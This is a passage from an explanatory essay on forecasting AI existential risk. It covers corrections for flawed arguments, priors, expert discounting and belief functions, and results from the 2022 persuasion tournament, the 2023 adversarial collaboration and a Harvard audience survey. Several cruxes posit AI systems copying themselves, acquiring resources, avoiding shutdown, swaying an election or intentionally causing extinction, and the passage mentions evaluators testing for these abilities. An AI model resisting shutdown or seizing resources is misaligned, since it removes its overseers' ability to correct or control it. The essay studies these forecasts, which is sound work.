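The pessimist's corrected forecast is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.059, so a reader who thinks the argument is probably wrong should still raise their estimate nearly sixfold, from 1% to 5.9%. The optimist's corrected forecast is 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0209, about 21 times the original, even though the base-rate argument is very likely to be sound. The corrections reduce the ratio between the two forecasts, originally 50% and 0.1%, from 500 to less than three.

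That agreement depends heavily on the fallbacks. With a fallback of 1%, the optimist's corrected forecast would be only 0.19%, and with a fallback of 20%, the pessimist's would be 23%. Someone who thinks the record of technology fails as a guide to AI still has to decide what probability they would assign without it, because the formula can't determine that number.

It is also easy to count the same doubt twice. A likelihood ratio of about 6 would move the probability from 1% to 5.9%, and a reader who chose a modest ratio because the argument might be flawed has already corrected for that doubt, so they should use only one of the two methods.

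Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. For AI the calculations are simple, as when Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities, so errors of theory and model are the larger worry. Physicists once accepted Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which he based on how fast the planet loses heat. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces more heat, so checking his calculations would not have revealed the mistake. The argument for misaligned agents has a similar flaw if "goal" is the wrong concept for describing what training produces, as does the argument from base rates if "technology" is the wrong category for AI.

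A second, independent argument can reduce the chance of error. Mangano and Steven Giddings argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate, that stable ones could not lose their electric charge in the way a disaster would require, and that the survival of dense stars ruled out fast-growing ones even if both of those claims were wrong. If the optimist about AI has a second argument for the same 0.1%, independent of the base rates and 80% likely to be sound, the chance that both arguments fail is only 2%, and the corrected forecast falls from 2.1% to 0.5%. But if both rely on people being able to notice and correct an agent's failures, they are likely to fail together and the second adds little.

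### When the prior decides the result

In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel thinks that when a risk is hard to analyse, evidence and arguments can move people only so far from their priors. Climate risk researchers can use tested models, historical data and precise concepts such as temperature. When Garfinkel wrote, AI misalignment researchers had abstract arguments with ambiguous terms, rough analogies, the single case of human evolution, and the behaviour of systems that would probably be very different from later ones. The prior therefore matters a great deal, and people's priors differ. Some seem to start near 50% and ask what evidence could lower their estimate, while Garfinkel and others start low and expect arguments for raising it. Since an argument only multiplies the odds people start with, the two groups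 could agree on the strength of every argument in the literature and still disagree about the danger.

Garfinkel also explains how a group of reasonable people could end up most worried about the risks they understand least. Someone who first hears of a plausible threat to human survival may reasonably put the chance that it is a major one at 10%, which means a 90% chance that better analysis would show it to be minor. Better understanding did reduce the worry about overpopulation, which alarmed many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s, but analysis hasn't settled the matter for AI, so the 10% stays. Garfinkel compares this to two slot machines that each have a 10% chance of being the kind that always pays. If you can look up the model number of only one, you will probably find that it never pays, and the machine you know nothing about is then the better bet.

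Commenters disagreed about whether 10% was too high or too low. One thought that about 99% of the things that prompt a "maybe that could be huge" reaction must turn out to be minor, because they could think of so many, which would put the prior at about 2% or less. Garfinkel replied that the 10% applied only to the most plausible candidates, and that honeybee collapse, for example, should start below 1%. Another commenter thought that building systems more powerful than people is alarming enough that a prior of 50% might be reasonable.

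He makes an exception for people who find the existing arguments nearly decisive, because they deny that the risk is hard to analyse. His post therefore can't show that the arguments are weak, but it explains why the choice between the technology prior and a much higher one matters so much to anyone who finds the arguments suggestive.

### Discounting the estimates of worried experts

Many people who can't judge the arguments rely on experts, and then wonder how much to discount the experts who are worried. Someone who finds the case for AI risk convincing is more likely to spend a career on it, so a field of worried specialists would form whether or not they were right. This makes their worry weak evidence. Worry is harder to explain away when it comes from people with an interest in dismissing the risk. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking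 the US government to help slow the development of the most advanced systems. Some may have had other motives, such as wanting rules that hold back competitors, but people generally don't ask governments to slow their own industry.

Discounting an expert should bring you back towards the view you would hold without them. If your prior is 1%, an expert says 40%, and you think their estimate has a 25% chance of being a good guide, the flawed-argument formula gives about 11%. If you don't trust the expert at all, you return to 1%. Continuing to cut the number until it looks sensible would be a mistake, because that treats the expert's bias as evidence of safety.

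*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a forum post from mid-2026, describes what its writer came to see as a mistake of this sort. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. A year earlier, the writer had assigned probabilities to eleven claims, any of which would block the path to doom if true, and reached a P(doom) of 37.5%. This seemed far too high, so the writer applied several "Bayes factors" (likelihood ratios) to account for failed prophecies of the end of the world, the lower estimates of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), and the apparent calm of AI developers and officials. Together, these factors divided the odds by about 17, which lowered the probability to 3.38%.

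The writer has since withdrawn that method. Most prophets of doom knew little about the science they feared, which makes them a poor comparison for leading AI researchers, and the insiders had not stayed calm. The factors also overlapped, since a superforecaster already knows that past prophecies failed. The writer now averages the model's own result, 42.22%, with the superforecasters' 0.88%, giving the superforecasters' figure 60% of the weight, to get 17.42%. The writer admits that the weight is largely arbitrary and that averaging on a logarithmic scale was another option. Averaging the log odds with the same weights would have given about 5%. The two decimal places in the title are more precise than the method can justify, but readers can see from the post which judgement produced most of the change.

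When experts report estimates that they have already adjusted towards one another's, anyone who averages them counts the shared opinion several times. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends separating "credence by my lights", which is based on one's own reading of the evidence, from "credence all things considered", which also allows for other people's views. Someone might hold 80% by their own lights and 60% all things considered. The unadjusted figure is usually more useful to publish, since other people can combine it with their own.

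### Whether a weak argument counts against its conclusion

A disappointing argument can be evidence against its conclusion if a true conclusion would probably have had a better one. For this reason, a reader who finishes a whole book on the dangers of AI unpersuaded might conclude that the danger is less likely than they had thought. But being unpersuaded doesn't by itself justify lowering their estimate, because their disbelief may come entirely from a low prior.

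Suppose your prior that a danger is real is 10%, and that the chance of a decisive argument for it appearing by now is 60% if it is real and 2% if it isn't. You have found only suggestive arguments. The chance of that is 40% if the danger is real and 98% if it isn't, a ratio of about 0.4, so your estimate should fall from 10% to about 4%. Now suppose that a danger from future systems would be hard to prove in advance, so that even a real one would have only a 5% chance of producing a decisive argument by now. The ratio becomes 0.97, and your estimate should hardly change.

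People disagree about which of these describes AI. MIRI expects that agreement will be hard to reach before anyone builds the systems it fears, and on that view the lack of proof means little. This position is coherent, but someone who predicts that there will be no decisive evidence can't also expect other people to become nearly certain.

Gwern's *Biased information as anti-information* treats each argument as a data point that normally moves your estimate towards the argument's conclusion. But if you know that someone has filtered the arguments, a weak one can rationally move your estimate the other way. When a lawyer with every reason to find an alibi produces only a character witness, the jury may reasonably infer that there was no alibi. Similarly, if a company has spent years looking for evidence that its AI is safe and offers only a comparison with electricity, we may reasonably infer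 that it found nothing stronger.

### Giving up the single probability

Every method so far produces a single number from inputs that are mostly guesses. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* warns that uncertainty is not evidence. A guess that fills a gap in knowledge may be wrong by a factor of thousands, and if it goes into a likelihood ratio, the answer will be wrong by the same factor. One such guess is the probability that someone would make a good argument for a danger that isn't real.

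Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes using additional measures. Imagine a die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Lohn distinguishes three questions about the next roll:

- How far does the evidence support a star? One side in six certainly has one, so *Belief* is 1/6.
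- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Only two sides certainly lack one, so *Plausibility* is 4/6.
- How probable is a star? Going by the sides you have seen, 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance. An analyst can record an opinion about AI in the same way, as three numbers that add up to 1: support for catastrophe, support for no catastrophe, and ignorance. The die would be written as [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To convert the three numbers back to a probability, Lohn ignores the third and divides the first by the sum of the first two.

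This can reveal a disagreement that a single probability hides. In one forecasting study, a sceptical group put the risk from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could see equally strong evidence for catastrophe. The sceptics might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which give those probabilities. They would then differ only over the strength of the evidence against catastrophe, which for many sceptics is largely the record of technology. Nobody asked the groups for these numbers, so the example shows only that such a disagreement is possible. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

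The example also shows how sensitive the conversion is to small changes in its inputs. There is so little evidence on either side that swapping the concerned group's two small numbers would change its probability from 25% to 75%.

Combining opinions raises more difficulties. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If each expert assigns the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If each assigns it to no catastrophe, a standard method called Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 4.2%, while Yager's rule, which counts conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results, and calls this an important shortcoming.

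The 4.2% is lower than either expert's estimate because Dempster's rule here works like the odds formula with a prior of 50%. Compared with 50%, estimates of 15% and 20% are both evidence against catastrophe. If the experts had started from a prior of 1% and raised it on separate evidence, the odds formula would combine their estimates into about 81%. Using belief functions has not removed the need for a prior, and readers can't dispute the 50% unless they know it is being assumed.

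Something similar happens when an analyst discounts an expert. In Lohn's example, the expert's opinion is [0.2, 0.8, 0] and the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable, so the discounted opinion is [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Ignorance, the third number, has risen to 70%, but the probability is still 20% because the method has no prior for it to move toward.

A pair of numbers is also harder to act on, because someone who might spend very little on preventing a catastrophe at 3% and a great deal at 32% must still choose between them. Lohn expects large Plausibility figures to motivate more aggressive policy, but a danger can have a high Plausibility merely because nobody has studied it. Lohn mainly claims that the extra measures help people think and communicate about risk. It is uncertain whether they are more accurate than probabilities, which analysts have had much more practice using.

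Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving an exact best guess and saying how far it might move, for instance by a factor of two after another hour's thought. Replacing 0.37 with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" throws away information. If two people both put the risk from misaligned agents at 5%, one might add that they expect to stay near 5% whatever happens, and the other that a year of good research could move their figure to 0.5% or 40%. They would place the same bet today, but the second has much more reason to fund the research.

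## What forecasting studies show about the two ways of reasoning

Base rates have a good reputation because they worked well for forecasts that people could check fairly soon. Some of the evidence comes from projects, such as Kahneman's textbook and the Japanese students' essays. Much of the rest comes from tournaments in which people assign probabilities to political events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that most research on this kind of forecasting covers geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one comparison of superforecasters with other entrants, questions were open for an average of 214 days.

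A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 reaches about 130 times as far ahead as that. Few studies have examined even 25-year forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one exception, a 2023 paper by Philip Tetlock and others on slow-changing features of world politics. Experts were much less accurate over 25 years than over two, but on at least some types of question they still beat a simple extrapolation of base rates. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that base rates are always more accurate at long range, or that experts can forecast reliably to the end of the century.

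Tournaments also depend on feedback, and nobody will get feedback on forecasts about 2100 for a long time. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk for this reason, and because it is hard to find short-term questions whose answers tell us much about the long run. Researchers have tried to address these problems by asking the same people both short-term and long-term questions, and by bringing together people who disagree to see whether either side can persuade the other.

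### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts, and the experts included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and existential-risk researchers at think tanks. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar reports that they deliberated in four stages and that the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate predictions.

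Scott Alexander explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The experts had the knowledge, the superforecasters had the skill at prediction, and together they should have been able to settle on good estimates. They did not. These were the medians for AI:

| | Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
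| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

(A catastrophe here means, roughly, the death of a tenth of humanity within five years.)

A likelihood ratio of about 8 would raise the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk from AI to the median expert's. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for the other extinction risks, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so some of the gap may not be specific to AI. People who study a danger may overrate it, or superforecasters may be too quick to dismiss anything unprecedented. But neither general tendency explains why the gap was much wider for AI than for the other risks.

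For both groups, the median for extinction is around a fifth or a quarter of the median for catastrophe. Dividing medians is a rough method, but the result suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians, who weigh evidence by something like the odds formula, but less so if the participants were looking for support for what they already believed and no result was likely to embarrass them soon. As evidence for the second explanation, they mention that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme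 short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

The first of these observations need not be a sign of bias, because someone who thinks the danger will come from systems that don't exist yet should make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and extreme ones for 2100. The second does look like a bias, but it is a common one, and a person can misjudge other people's opinions without being wrong about AI. A good Bayesian might also learn little from four months of arguments they had mostly heard before. It is harder to excuse how little each side reacted to learning that many thoughtful people had made very different forecasts. That makes sense only if each side thought poorly of the other's reasoning.

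### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
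| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each row can serve as a small test of which group understood AI progress better. The olympiad result, for example, was 3.7 times as probable on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for the four results gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this would be correct only if the results were independent. All four depend on how fast the same kind of AI system improved, so the real ratio must be much lower, though it still favours the experts.

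Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than either group expected. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

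Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The two groups both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no sign that even the median beat trend extrapolation.

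The success of the simple rules gives sceptics about AI risk some support for relying on base rates. But the institute explains that the rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works very well on such questions until something changes, and it would have failed badly on the four AI questions. Both sides can also extrapolate trends, since the trend in human survival is reassuring but worried forecasters often cite the trend in AI capabilities.

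Worried forecasters can fairly say that low estimates of the risk now need revising if they relied on slow AI progress. The results don't confirm the danger, though, because a system that wins a gold medal in mathematics may be perfectly obedient. The AI questions also don't show that experts are better forecasters in general, because the experts' worse performance on climate questions offset their advantage on AI.

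The correlations between accuracy on the short-term questions and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. With only 38 short-term questions, few of them about AI, a modest correlation could have gone unnoticed, so this doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-range questions. But nobody can yet settle the argument by pointing to the track record of the people on their side. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

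### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

Several critics thought the tournament had not properly tested the arguments. Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and that a couple of months discussing it alongside a dozen other questions wasn't long enough to absorb it. Another participant hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If the critics were right, people who spent longer on the subject with better opponents should have come closer to agreeing.

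The institute tried this in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and only one subject, using a method called adversarial collaboration. People who disagree first show that they can describe each other's views fairly, and then try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues give the full account, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues 2025) later described the work in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

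The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven participants, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers expected this group to put the risk above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and in mostly moderated video calls, and the sceptics also read recommended material on AI risk and questioned outside specialists.

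The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study's definition covers only human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. A future in which billions of people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to AI would not count.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
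|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 208 times as high at the end. The most worried sceptic ended at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%, but the typical members remained far apart. The groups also disagreed about a less extreme outcome, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the dispute isn't just about whether a few people in remote places would survive.

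Even the small changes in the estimates had little to do with debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, a rare case of someone changing their mind because of a reference class. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

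Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Concerned participants could explain that extinction requires many things to go wrong and that killing everybody is hard, and sceptics could explain why aligning an AI system might be difficult and why competition could make developers careless. The one mismatch was that sceptics were much more likely to list, as a good argument for worry, that we should be careful about anything that might be extremely dangerous, however unlikely. That argument supports taking precautions but doesn't justify a higher probability estimate.

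Stubbornness is also fairly common in projects of this kind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, in which they were asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars in such projects can often run a new experiment together, but nobody could run one to test forecasts about the year 2100.

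### How to measure a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger disputed question. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 candidates, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For the most promising, everyone estimated how likely the event in the question was and how high the risk of existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated what the risk would have to be if it didn't.

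Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux in two ways. One of these, "value of information", measures how much the answer can be expected to change one person's view. An event scores well only if it is reasonably likely to happen and would make a real difference to that view. In their example, Alice puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate will rise to 28% if that happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't, which makes it a good crux by the study's standards.

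Alice's two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average 20%, her starting estimate. If she expected to be more worried on average after hearing the answer, she should already be more worried now. For the same reason, a sceptic who starts at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or above, because a 10% chance of 1% already contributes 0.1% to the average.

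The other score, "value of discrimination", measures how much closer two people can expect their views to be once they both know the answer. The best crux on this measure was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. It was the most promising crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

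The calculation for a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, goes as follows.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the finding is, so the measure combines their two figures, taking the geometric mean of their odds, which comes to about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that chance gives

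expected gap = 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

Rosenberg and colleagues report a gap of 21.48 points, 5.35% smaller than the original. The rounded figures above give a reduction of a little under 5%, possibly because the study's formal measure uses a logarithmic scale instead of plain differences. On either figure, the best question that 22 people could find in eight weeks would leave about 95% of this disagreement in place.

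The reason is partly mathematical. Yael, like Alice, can't expect her estimate to change on average. If we use her own 31.5% chance of the finding, her two possible estimates average 22.9%, and the expected gap doesn't shrink. It shrinks only when we use the combined chance of 22%, which is lower because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than she does. A crux can close a large gap only if two people disagree sharply about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean.

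Two people can disagree widely about the risk of extinction mainly because they expect different things in the next few years. Suppose Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but they agree that it will be 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it doesn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so their dispute will be mostly resolved by 2030. Among the real participants, a large gap would remain even if testers found the dangerous abilities. The median sceptic would move to 1% and the median concerned participant would stay at 25%.

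Most of the convergence expected from the METR question would come from concerned participants lowering their estimates if the testers found nothing, with the median falling from 25% to about 23%. A positive finding would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. Some concerned participants thought a positive finding would reassure them a little, because it would mean the testers had caught the problem in time.

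There may also have been better cruxes that nobody thought of, and 2030 is early for a question about 2100. The results may also be weak because people imagine different things when they read the same words. If the question describes an AI that resists being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system defying a government, while someone who doesn't may picture a minor lab result that only technically meets the definition. Each then reports how much the event they pictured would worry them.

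Several popular topics had no value as cruxes for the median member of either group, including whether American economic growth would average 4% until 2030 and whether the government would require tests before companies release AI systems. Every concerned participant gave at least a 15% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, while every sceptic gave less than 12%. But participants disagreed, even within each group, about what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought it would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that an AI able to produce that much growth would be powerful and therefore dangerous, and others that people must have learned to control it.

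### What each group counts as evidence

The sceptics mostly wanted demonstrations. They doubted that a theoretical argument with many steps was much use for predicting how a complicated world would turn out. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 1% or somewhat more if an AI system, acting on its own, changed the result of a democratic election by 2030, or if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events.

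One candidate crux was whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples, in different fields, of AI models pursuing the kinds of intermediate goals that the instrumental convergence argument predicts, such as gaining resources. Such examples would not have changed the median member's view in either group. One concerned participant thought they would be easy to produce. A sceptic who had already reviewed a paper of this kind said it just meant that people wouldn't trust AI to act as an agent. The sceptic's confidence seems to rest on people's ability to react in time, which a laboratory result does not weaken.

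The concerned participants put much more weight on theory than the sceptics did. Both groups gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, most people who have thought carefully about the alignment problem will believe there is a solution that works in principle. If that happened, the median estimate among the concerned would fall from 25% to 2%, but the median among the sceptics would not change.

Each group also listened mainly to its own kind of expert. Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether the median estimate of extinction risk from AI among the tournament's superforecasters would rise to 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. The median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6% in that case, while seven of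 the nine sceptics who answered the question wouldn't change theirs at all. The concerned group was slightly more open to the other side's experts. They would learn something if the superforecasters changed their minds, though less than half as much as the sceptics would on the study's scale.

Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants were not planning simply to copy their peers. When people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too, but a change of mind by people whose reasoning you think is poor could have any cause. For the same reason, learning what the researchers think in 2030 would probably push the two groups further apart. The researchers will most likely still be worried, which would make the concerned group slightly more worried and would not change the sceptics' views.

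The groups also disagree about how often people can make a persuasive argument of many steps for something false, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Sceptics think this happens all the time, and one cited the Y2K computer bug as an example of a theory that had little to do with what followed. Concerned participants doubt that people can learn much from past technologies, or any other reference class, about a technology that would change the world so radically. Both groups accept that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or that this species will go on surviving next to something more intelligent than itself. One participant traced the difference to "default-success" reasoning, which starts by assuming survival, and "default-failure"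 reasoning, which starts by assuming disaster.

### The next thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a much longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. Outcomes counted if they were caused by misaligned AI or human misuse, and the fall in well-being also counted if it was caused by an accident. The groups expected these outcomes at different times, but they gave similar and substantial chances of at least one happening by the year 3023, with a median of 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

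| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

Both groups expected "powerful AI", which exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, to arrive by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the eleven sceptics, three of whom answered "never". The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, robots to lag behind software, and society to be slow or unwilling to use powerful AI. They gave a 20.4% chance that it would be invented by 2100 but not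 widely deployed, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

These answers suggest that the sceptics relied less on the technology prior than on another lesson from history, that the world changes slowly. Someone who sees a 30% chance that AI will eventually do terrible harm doesn't think that new technologies can be trusted to go well. The belief in slow change is easier to test, because people can see whether AI is spreading and improving faster than earlier technologies did.

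The two groups agree less than the totals suggest, though, because people can expect AI to go badly without having misaligned agents in mind. The median probability that an AI system would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the sceptics. The sceptics were more worried that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, at 4% against 2%.

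The narrow definition of existential catastrophe may also exaggerate the dispute. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary commented that their estimates were otherwise close to the concerned group's, but they thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The reader was also unsure whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people chose to follow the advice of AI systems that really served their interests. Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily consider such a displacement bad.

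### How reliable the answers are

Twenty-two people are too few to represent forecasters or AI researchers in general, and the organisers picked them because they disagreed. The results show how two particular camps reason but can't show how common either view is. Many of the cruxes scored so closely that their order could be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows whether people can accurately predict how they would react to future events, and the study itself gives reasons for doubt. When concerned participants spent ten minutes considering how two escalating lethal events would change the risk of existential catastrophe, their median estimate of the risk after such events was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, so an event that had looked alarming now looked mildly reassuring. Concerned participants also tended to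 say that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates. But when policymakers later started paying attention to AI, some of these participants lowered their estimates substantially, in one case from 60% to 30%.

This matters for anyone who hopes to settle the dispute by agreeing on cruxes in advance. A sceptic who says today that a certain demonstration would raise their estimate tenfold may find it less impressive than expected when it happens, and a worried researcher may find a failed prediction easier to explain away than they had expected. Writing the forecasts down at least lets others see when people don't update as they said they would, which was one of the purposes of the project.

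### What one evening of discussion can do

The participants in these studies were unusually well informed, or became so. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed a more ordinary audience at a Harvard University event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

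Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after. They gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
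|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, people's estimates had little to do with how much they knew about the subject. Afterwards, newcomers were more worried than people who knew more. This fits the idea that an argument is evidence only the first time you hear it, but it also fits the possibility that newcomers hadn't yet heard the best replies. We can't tell which explanation is right because there were too few experts; the 20% figure for them represents two people. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, after an evening when the only invited speaker was on one side.

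Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise, comparing the hypothesis that the event tended to push estimates up with the hypothesis that it was equally likely to push them either way. This is strong evidence that the audience's answers shifted, but it isn't evidence about AI. Although the survey was anonymous, some of the shift may come from people who felt they should give the speaker the answer he wanted. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors.

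The audience was also far from typical, since people who spend an evening on a book with this title are usually already interested in the danger. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer to a similar question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, although that question didn't ask people to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded.

Measured in odds, the Harvard audience changed its view only slightly more than the sceptics of 2023 did in eight weeks. The audience's average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which multiplies them by 1.2. In percentage points the changes look very different (6.4 against 0.02), so percentage points can be a misleading measure of open-mindedness. The comparison is loose because it sets an average against a median, and the Harvard median rose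 more than the average did, from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

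## The charge that each side treats its own view as the default

Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration barely changed their views after eight weeks of argument, perhaps partly because each side expected the other to prove its case. Optimists want proof that AI will be an exception, since people have survived every technology so far. Pessimists point out that many species died out after a more capable one arrived, and they ask for proof that a more capable agent would spare us. Nobody can supply either proof, so both sides can keep their original views.

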